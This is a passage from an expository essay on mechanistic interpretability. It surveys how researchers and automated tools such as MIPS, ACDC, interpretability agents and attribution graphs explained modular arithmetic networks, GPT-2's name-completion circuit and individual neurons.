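Knowing the algorithm also helped Nanda and colleagues explain grokking. At each stage of training, they measured the network's performance with only the five frequencies and without them. The circuit for addition formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, when *weight decay*, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, later researchers explained grokking as a competition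 between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this explanation to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising, and confirmed the prediction in experiments.

### Would a search have found the circles?

Programs computed the Fourier transforms, fitted the curves and ran the ablations, but people decided which calculations to run and recognised the trigonometric identities in the results. Tom Lieberum first noticed the periodic patterns, and Neel Nanda worked out the algorithm, which he had not predicted. The analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort".

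An automated search over standard transforms would probably have found the circles too. It would have tried the Fourier transform early, and six large values out of 56 are easy to detect. The result would have shown that the embedding consists of a few waves, and someone would still have had to work out that the network uses them to add angles. But that is a fairly small step for anyone who knows the trigonometric identities, and a program could test those too.

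Multiplication is a harder case. Two research groups had analysed networks that multiply modulo a prime and concluded that they use every frequency, so there seemed to be no simple algorithm to find. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer like Nanda's to multiply modulo 113 and got the same result from the standard Fourier transform, with none of the 512 neurons following a single frequency.

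Nguyen then put the numbers in a different order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. If we label each number with its exponent, the labels of 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding the labels of two numbers modulo 4 gives the label of their product. For 3 × 4, the labels are 3 and 2, which add up to 5, or 1 modulo 4. This is the label of 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

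Modulo 113, every nonzero number is a power of 3, and its label is the exponent. After Nguyen sorted the numbers by label, 496 of the 512 neurons followed a single frequency, and the embedding had four large frequencies. The network was again adding angles, but they were based on the labels instead of the numbers themselves. Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes, and in about 80% of the networks trained modulo 113 from different random starting points.

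A search over standard transforms would have missed this, as did people who relied on the standard transform. The relabelling is old mathematics, so a program with a longer list of transforms could have found it. For such tasks, Nguyen recommends using the Fourier transform that belongs to the relevant *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations. This requires knowing which group the task involves. *Harmonics of Learning* (2023) shows that the group sometimes needn't be known in advance. It proves that when certain kinds of network give the same output however a group transforms the input, their weights match the waves used in that group's Fourier transform. Researchers can therefore recover the group's entire multiplication table from the weights.

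Theorists have since explained much of why the waves appear. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends such results to other groups. Someone who started from this theory would know which transform to try before examining the network. But the theorists knew what to explain because others had already found the waves inside trained networks.

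### Extracting programs automatically

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the whole process. Their system, MIPS, trains the smallest network it can find that performs a task, then simplifies the weights without changing what the network does. Next, it checks whether the network's internal states form clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. If they do, MIPS lists how each state leads to the next, searches for a short formula that fits the list, and produces a Python program.

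MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Its programs included the carrying method for adding binary numbers, which it found without any human examples of code. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, which was given examples of inputs and outputs but no network, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed.

MIPS mostly failed at modular addition. It solved the task of keeping a running total modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. These were recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time, so the task differs from Nanda's. More generally, MIPS had trouble when a few entries in its list of states were wrong. Michaud and colleagues note that a person can see the formula in such a list despite the errors, while their search for an exact match fails. This is a clear case of people seeing what a search missed, although a search that tolerates a few errors might also find the formula. MIPS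 also failed when a network stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate states.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic method for transformers that uses RASP, a family of small programming languages designed to express what transformers compute. The method rewrites a trained transformer as a long RASP program, then uses experiments on its parts to find a shorter program that is still sufficient. It often recovered simple programs from small transformers that had learned to handle longer inputs than those in their training data.

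People still choose the vocabulary for these systems. MIPS can only find bits, whole numbers and formulas built from a fixed set of operations, and the other method can only find RASP programs. An interpretability agent could choose its own vocabulary, but modular addition is no longer a good test for one because the agent may remember Nanda's famous analysis. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead tests agents on 84 small transformers with circuits known in advance, partly to reduce the chance that agents rely on memory.

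### The clock and the pizza

Someone who finds the right circles in a network can still misread what the network does with them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call Nanda's algorithm the *clock*. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one in which attention always gave the two inputs equal weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. But the clock needs attention to multiply values from one input by values from the other, and the network with fixed attention had learned a different algorithm, which the researchers call the *pizza*.

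The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Modulo 5, the midpoint between 3 and 4 is at 252 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 504 degrees, which is the same as 144 degrees, the position of 2. The numbers 0 and 2 also add to 2, and their midpoint is at 72 degrees, which doubles to 144 as well. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is closest to, like finding the right pair of opposite slices in a pizza.

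Midpoints of numbers that are far apart lie closer to the centre, where the slices are narrow. The score therefore has an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

With k = 1, the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for both pairs. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.81 for 3 and 4, but only 0.31 for 0 and 2. If two numbers are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about the right answer. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

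For a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A researcher who knew only about the clock might have accepted 75% as a decent fit with some noise. Zhong and colleagues noticed that the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs, which it shouldn't do in a clock. They built an automatic measure of this dependence and used it to sort many networks. Some used neither algorithm and placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

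McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both algorithms carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares hundreds of modular addition circuits and also finds them similar.

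Both descriptions can be right. The shared account explains why a network uses several frequencies, whichever algorithm it has learned. But to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we need to know whether it has learned the clock or the pizza algorithm.

### Two readings of the same shuffles

The disagreement over group multiplication was more serious, because it concerned the same networks. The networks learned to combine two shuffles of, for instance, five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and the order of the two shuffles matters, unlike the order of two numbers in addition.

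Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the clock algorithm to this task in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A matrix is a grid of numbers that can describe a rotation or a reflection. Mathematicians can assign matrices to the shuffles so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. Chughtai et al. argued that the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Modular addition is then the special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

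Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found neurons that respond to *cosets*, which are sets of shuffles that share a property, such as moving the top card to third place. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to the bottom, we know that the top card ends up at the bottom without knowing where the other four go. Enough facts like this determine the final order of all the cards. Stander and colleagues advised researchers to treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

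Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both groups had overlooked (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). With four cards, the structure can be a tetrahedron, with one corner for each card. Every shuffle of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. The matrix describes how the whole shape moves, while a coset specifies where one corner goes. For five cards, the shape has five corners and needs four dimensions. Each neuron's weights depend on a pair of corners, and the network has neurons for every pair.

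This explains why both earlier accounts seemed to fit, since each described a different aspect of the same structure. Wu and colleagues present their account as a step towards unifying the two, and it works better for some networks than others. They measured this by using the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of the networks trained on five cards, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95%. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any network.

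### Thousands of explanations for one network

In these disputes, further work showed how the rival accounts were related. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Several methods of computing XOR give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case.

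The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and each circuit had, on average, 536 interpretations that matched its activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. A place counted as a match only if changing its activations (patching) affected the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all.

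The median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons per layer increased from two to five. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't reliably leave just one. But training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

The totals overstate some of these conflicts. If a network has two copies of the same mechanism, two different circuits can each be sufficient, and they conflict only if someone claims that the network uses just one. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added, so testing an explanation on them rules out far less than testing one on the 12,769 inputs of a network that adds modulo 113. Even so, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that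 distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

This problem affects both people and automated tools. A program that stops at the first explanation to pass its tests may have found just one of thousands that would pass. A person who finds an explanation that makes sense may prefer it because it is familiar, as the clock explanation was. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any explanation that serves its purpose or testing explanations in more ways.

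### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed the test that Wu and colleagues used. We can always prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, but this takes a long time. A good explanation of the network should allow a shorter proof that skips most of the inputs and still guarantees nearly the same accuracy.

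The researchers tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so the largest number usually dominates. Since the positions of the numbers hardly matter, a proof only requires checking sequences with at most three different numbers and assuming the worst case for the rest.

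| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees much less, even though the networks are just as accurate as before. The loss comes from parts of the weights that look like noise. They introduce small errors that mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the most harmful combination. Over several steps, this can make the guarantee useless. For some of the short proofs, it fell below 0.001%.

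A plausible but wrong explanation can't raise the score on this test, because a program checks the explanation against the actual weights and any mismatch lowers the guarantee. The test also shows where an explanation has gaps. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the neurons in a pizza network double the angle of the midpoint, but only by running them on every input. Yip and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons do it. Each neuron acts like one thin strip under a curve, and adding up the strips approximates the area, which gives the doubled angle. The error in such approximations is well understood, so Yip and colleagues could bound the network's error without trying every input.

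A compact proof does not show that an explanation is the only one, since two explanations might allow equally good proofs. These proofs also concern accuracy, so they help little in explaining why a network makes its mistakes. The score does not measure whether a person can follow the explanation.

### Explanations without a reader

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Jacob Hilton works, has built a research programme to find formal explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can use, whether or not any person understands them. Such an explanation might be as large as the network itself.

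ARC's explanations resemble proofs but give a best estimate instead of a guarantee. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two particular neurons are both active, and each is active on one input in a thousand. Without further information, a proof can only guarantee that the network does the dangerous thing on at most one input in a thousand, because the neurons might always be active together. ARC's method starts by presuming that they are independent, which gives an estimate of one in a million. If the explanation then adds that both neurons respond to the same feature, the estimate goes up. Unexplained noise weakens this kind of estimate less than it weakens a compact proof, because the method doesn't assume the worst about the noise.

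An explanation of a network could be used to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in testing. It could also be used to flag an input on which the network gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. A computer could do this by checking whether the explanation for the network's usual behaviour also accounts for its answer on that input.

If the programme succeeds, people might no longer need to choose the right basis or recognise the Pizza algorithm. It would also partly address Méloux and colleagues' worry, since two explanations that lead to the same accurate estimates would be equally useful. But someone would still have to specify which behaviour counts as dangerous. And an explanation that nobody can read would be of little use for microscope AI, which is meant to help people learn what the network has learned.

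## Explaining how GPT-2 completes a sentence

Researchers could run the arithmetic networks on every possible input, but a language model accepts too many inputs for that, so they tend to pick one narrow task and look for the circuit behind it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The model gives every possible next word a score, and in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences, the right name scored higher than the wrong one. Researchers have since used search algorithms and AI agents to study the same task, so we can compare what each found.

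### A circuit of 26 attention heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 *attention heads* each, or 144 in all. Heads move information between words. At each position, a head compares a *query* from that position with a *key* from that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the more the head attends to the key's position and the more information it copies from there. The layers also contain neurons, which Wang and colleagues mostly did not study.

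A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and answering with the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went", which signals that "John" appeared earlier and where |
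| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", collect these signals and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers stop working |

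The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. Suppose a name mover's query matches all three names equally well, with a score of 2 each. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so if we ignore the other words, each name gets a third of the attention. If the S-inhibition heads lower the score of both "Johns" to 0, "Mary" gets 79% of the attention and each "John" gets 11%.

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They used *path patching*, which replaces a head's activation with one from a sentence about three unrelated people, but only along the direct path to a chosen part of the network. Patching the paths from three heads to the output greatly reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". These heads attended strongly to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that the heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, they calculated what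 each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads increased the lead when patched, and passed the same test when the sign of their output was reversed. The researchers speculate that these two heads help the model hedge its predictions.

They then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". By varying the names and their positions separately, the researchers learned that these heads transmit both which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and that the position matters more.

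The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate token heads. Patching these heads from sentences with a different position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching them from sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. The researchers also ran the heads on random strings of words, where the duplicate token heads still attended to earlier copies of the current word. They had planned to check the weights of these heads too, but ran out of time.

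Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup heads. They had removed all three name movers at once to check for any they had missed, and the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. Only four of those eight had closely resembled name movers before the removal. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

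### How much the circuit explains

When the researchers kept the 26 heads and replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, "Mary" still had 87% of its original lead. But they didn't replace the neurons' activations. The model can't do the task when all the neuron layers after the first are removed, so the neurons must contribute something that the explanation leaves out.

A complete circuit should also respond like the whole model when both lose the same heads. This circuit did so when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. They then ran a greedy search, which builds up a set one head at a time to make the circuit and the model differ as much as possible. It found sets for which the difference reached 87% of the model's normal lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. A simple search therefore found a gap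 that the researchers had missed when they removed heads by their own categories.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model wrongly rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. The result is still useful evidence because the prediction concerned a kind of sentence they hadn't used to find the circuit.

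### Automating the search for a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided this kind of work into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with example sentences and a measure of success. They decide which parts to divide the network into, such as heads or single neurons. Then they patch one connection after another to find those that matter. The algorithm ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, does the third step. It treats the network as a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another:

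1. Start at the output, with every edge in place.
2. Choose an edge into the current component, and replace what passes along it with the value from an altered sentence, such as one with different names.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. After testing every edge into this component, move on to the next one, working back towards the input.

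One test used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the researchers' circuit. On the sentences about Mary and John, ACDC took eight minutes to find nine heads that can do the task together, all of which were among Wang's 26.

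ACDC missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold it found them, but it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported. Conmy and colleagues count these extra heads as errors, but warn that circuits found by hand are not fully reliable either. Some of the extra heads may be ones that people missed, since the greedy search had already shown that the set of 26 heads is incomplete.

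In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, ACDC did add to the human account. Researchers had included one head because it improved their circuit's performance, and ACDC showed where that head fits in the circuit. However, the researchers had noticed that another head does two jobs at different positions in the text. ACDC's results didn't show this because Conmy and colleagues had not given ACDC separate components for each position.

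ACDC can also miss redundant parts. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name. Deleting the first changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Deleting the second then ruins the answer, so ACDC keeps it. The finished circuit contains only one of the two heads, and the order of the tests determines which. The results also depend on the values ACDC substitutes for the parts it deletes. On two toy networks, it did poorly with values from altered inputs but recovered the exact circuit with zeros.

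Even a perfect run would only give us a list of edges. If ACDC keeps the edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover, we know that the edge carries something important, but not whether that is a name, a position or something else. Wang and colleagues found this out by designing sentences in which the name and the position pointed to different answers. A program could have run this experiment, but someone had to think of it, and Conmy and colleagues left that part to the researcher.

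### Agents that explain the parts

By 2026, researchers were giving this job to AI agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six published analyses of circuits, including Wang's. They built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of each circuit and asked it to explain them. The agent proposed several hypotheses at a time, wrote its own test sentences, ran experiments such as patching, and revised its hypotheses. For example, to test whether a head depends on people's names, it tried a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether each explanation matched the published one.

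The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single prompt. Both systems often agreed with the human experts, though not consistently, and the agent did no better overall than the single prompt.

Part of the agreement may come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about Wang's circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual heads by number along with their roles. During the analysis, however, it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms. To test how much it relied on the experiments, they mixed shuffled values into the results. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so memory can't account for all of the performance. At lower noise levels accuracy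 barely changed, which could mean either that the model was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern.

The published explanations weren't always right either. Researchers had labelled one head in another small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. The original label came from sentences like the one about Mary and John, so the head might behave more consistently there. Even so, a reader would expect a "previous-token" head to attend to the previous token most of the time. Comparing the agent's answer with the published work would have counted this finding against it.

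Haklay and colleagues therefore devised a test that doesn't depend on human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. A grouping scores well if swaps within a group change the output less than swaps between groups. On the five circuits they tested, the experts' groupings scored at least as well as the average run of either AI system. The best AI runs beat the experts on three circuits, but on the largest, with 64 heads, even the best run scored far below the experts. These results are some of the clearest evidence in this case that people contributed something, although they show only how well people grouped the heads, not whether they described them correctly.

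### Circuits with known answers

Testing an agent on networks with known circuits avoids relying on papers it may have memorised or on doubtful labels. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 small transformers, which contain 163 components to explain. The researchers' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times.

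HyVE chose the right label from five options for 67 to 79% of the components, depending on the language model behind it. This is less impressive given that 72 of the 163 components share one label, so always choosing that label would score 44%. The agent's written descriptions were weaker, with average scores from 0.25 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is fully correct.

The stronger models rarely failed at forming a hypothesis. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, nearly all the hypotheses from three of the four models followed from the agent's observations. Most failures came during validation. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93% of the time, but its plans more often failed to test the whole hypothesis. In one case, an agent proposed that a component gathers information from earlier words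 to detect spam, then planned an experiment that didn't test whether it gathers that information. Better models may soon make fewer coding errors, but noticing that an experiment doesn't test the claim takes scientific judgement, and people get this wrong too, as they did with the cat and car neuron.

An agent can also reach the right answer without examining the network properly. On 31 of the circuits, the researchers compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent that was free to choose its own method. The two identified the network's task equally often, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and relied on the example inputs and outputs.

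The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE explained eight of the ten components correctly and the other two partly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored highest for descriptions on the small networks, HyVE got only one fully right and seven wrong. Its explanations often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activation resembled the answer, although interventions showed that the component had little effect.

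### Graphs of larger models

An attention head may do many unrelated jobs on different texts, so researchers at Anthropic look for smaller parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a method closely related to sparse autoencoders. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's neurons using a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, a program calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an *attribution graph*, which the program then prunes, typically removing 90% of the nodes with a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained.

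A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A person then labels the features and groups those with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried automating both tasks, but generally found human labels more reliable, and no automatic grouping was good enough for all their purposes. The right grouping depends on the prompt. When a model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the letter D mattered for this prompt.

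Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was offering to customers. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the middle step, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

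Some graphs contradicted what the researchers expected. They thought the model would choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line of verse, but they found features for "rabbit" active before the line began. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". A program drew the graph, but the researchers had to interpret it to reach this explanation, which they would not have proposed without it.

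According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one of these circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even these examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The features don't fully reproduce the original activations, so each graph includes *error nodes* for the difference, which nobody can interpret.

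The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended to the word it came from. This would leave out the most important step in Wang's circuit, where the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". A graph could show "Mary" reaching the output without explaining why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns and add those explanations to the graphs.

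### Automating the reading

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let people produce these graphs for openly available models. Others soon tried to reduce the human work, as in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the grouping and labelling, using a model's own neurons instead of learned features. It groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and push the output in the same direction. A language model then describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description.

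On eight groups from questions like the one about Dallas, the system's descriptions predicted what activates a group about as well as human ones (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). They were better at predicting a group's effect on the output (0.81 compared with 0.65). But the system writes several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best on this kind of test, which gives it an advantage over people who weren't writing for the test. The researchers also chose the number of groups themselves.

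Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They gave a language model short descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to group the features. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the model's groups scored at least as well as the human ones on automated measures of interpretability. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the middle step in 97. In two of the other three, people found a relevant feature that the model had failed to group. The method costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph, while a full human annotation can take one to two hours.

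Patel and colleagues' method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that people had found. To understand how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation over all pairs of two-digit numbers. Stripes and grids in the plots revealed that some features track the last digit of the sum and others its approximate size. Such patterns are hard to detect from the few examples of text activating each feature that Patel and colleagues' method relied on. People did better because they chose a better way to look at the data, much as Nguyen did by reordering the numbers in modular multiplication.

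Patel and colleagues also used their method to look for new findings. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, which would have taken one person roughly six months to a year of full-time work by hand. A language model rated how interesting each graph was, using criteria the researchers had written. The researchers read the ten it selected and judged two interesting. In one, GPT-2 had to continue "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". It predicted "Fork", and features for rivers were active even though the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let it continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river. The researchers reviewed only the ten selected graphs, so we don't know how many other interesting ones there were.

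## Automatic descriptions of neurons and features

Patel and colleagues could ask a language model to group the features in a graph because each feature already had a short description. Large models have far more neurons and features than people could describe, so researchers usually get the descriptions from a language model too. If these descriptions were good enough, nobody would have to look at the neurons.

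Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt in 2023, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model that completes the sentence about Mary and John. They also used GPT-4 to score the descriptions.

### How to score a description

In notes for a seminar, Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the method, which has three steps:

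1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text, find the 20 that activate a neuron most, and ask GPT-4 for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Give another copy of GPT-4 the description, but not the activations. Ask it to predict how active the neuron will be at each word of some test passages.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the score.

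Take an imaginary neuron that responds only to the word "Wednesday", and two possible descriptions of it. For the sentence "We met on Wednesday, not Thursday", the predictions might look like this:

| Word | Actual activation | Prediction from "days of the week" | Prediction from "the word Wednesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 10 | 10 |
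| not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The second description scores 1, the maximum. The first scores 0.63 because of the mistake about Thursday. But on the sentence "We met on Wednesday, not before", both descriptions would score 1, so the result depends on the choice of test passages.

Correlation also ignores scale, so predicting 5 instead of 10 for "Wednesday" would not change the score. Bills and colleagues also used a stricter score that avoids this. While GPT-2 XL runs, a program replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how far the output probabilities shift. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation. If the predictions shift the output by 0.02 and the average shifts it by 0.08, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. This takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.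 They also worried that GPT-4 might write descriptions that help another copy of GPT-4 but mean little to a person. When they tested this, people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

Most descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of the total, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. The researchers found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to understand, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models.

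A low score has several possible causes. The description may be wrong, or the second copy of GPT-4 may have used a correct description badly. The neuron may also do several unrelated things, or represent a concept that people have no word for. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the last would be the most interesting to anyone who wants to learn from a network.

### Descriptions by people and by machines

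People soon lost their lead over automated methods. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a more recent language model. They had a language model write 25 descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the highest score.

Writing many descriptions helps because a plausible one can be wrong. For one neuron, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while another that listed fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds to sequences of letters, some of which appear in the word "stable".

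For comparison, four experts described several neurons, and the one with the best scores then described 100. This expert saw the same examples as the machine and could revise each description after seeing its score. The machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and the expert's scored 0.55.

This comparison favours the machine in some ways. It had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three. The model that predicted activations had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a predictor that had no such training, the machine still did slightly better, averaging 0.38 to the expert's 0.34. The machine was also far cheaper, at about 5 cents per neuron. At the expert's speed of 3.6 minutes per neuron, one person would have needed nearly 14 years of full-time work to describe the whole model.

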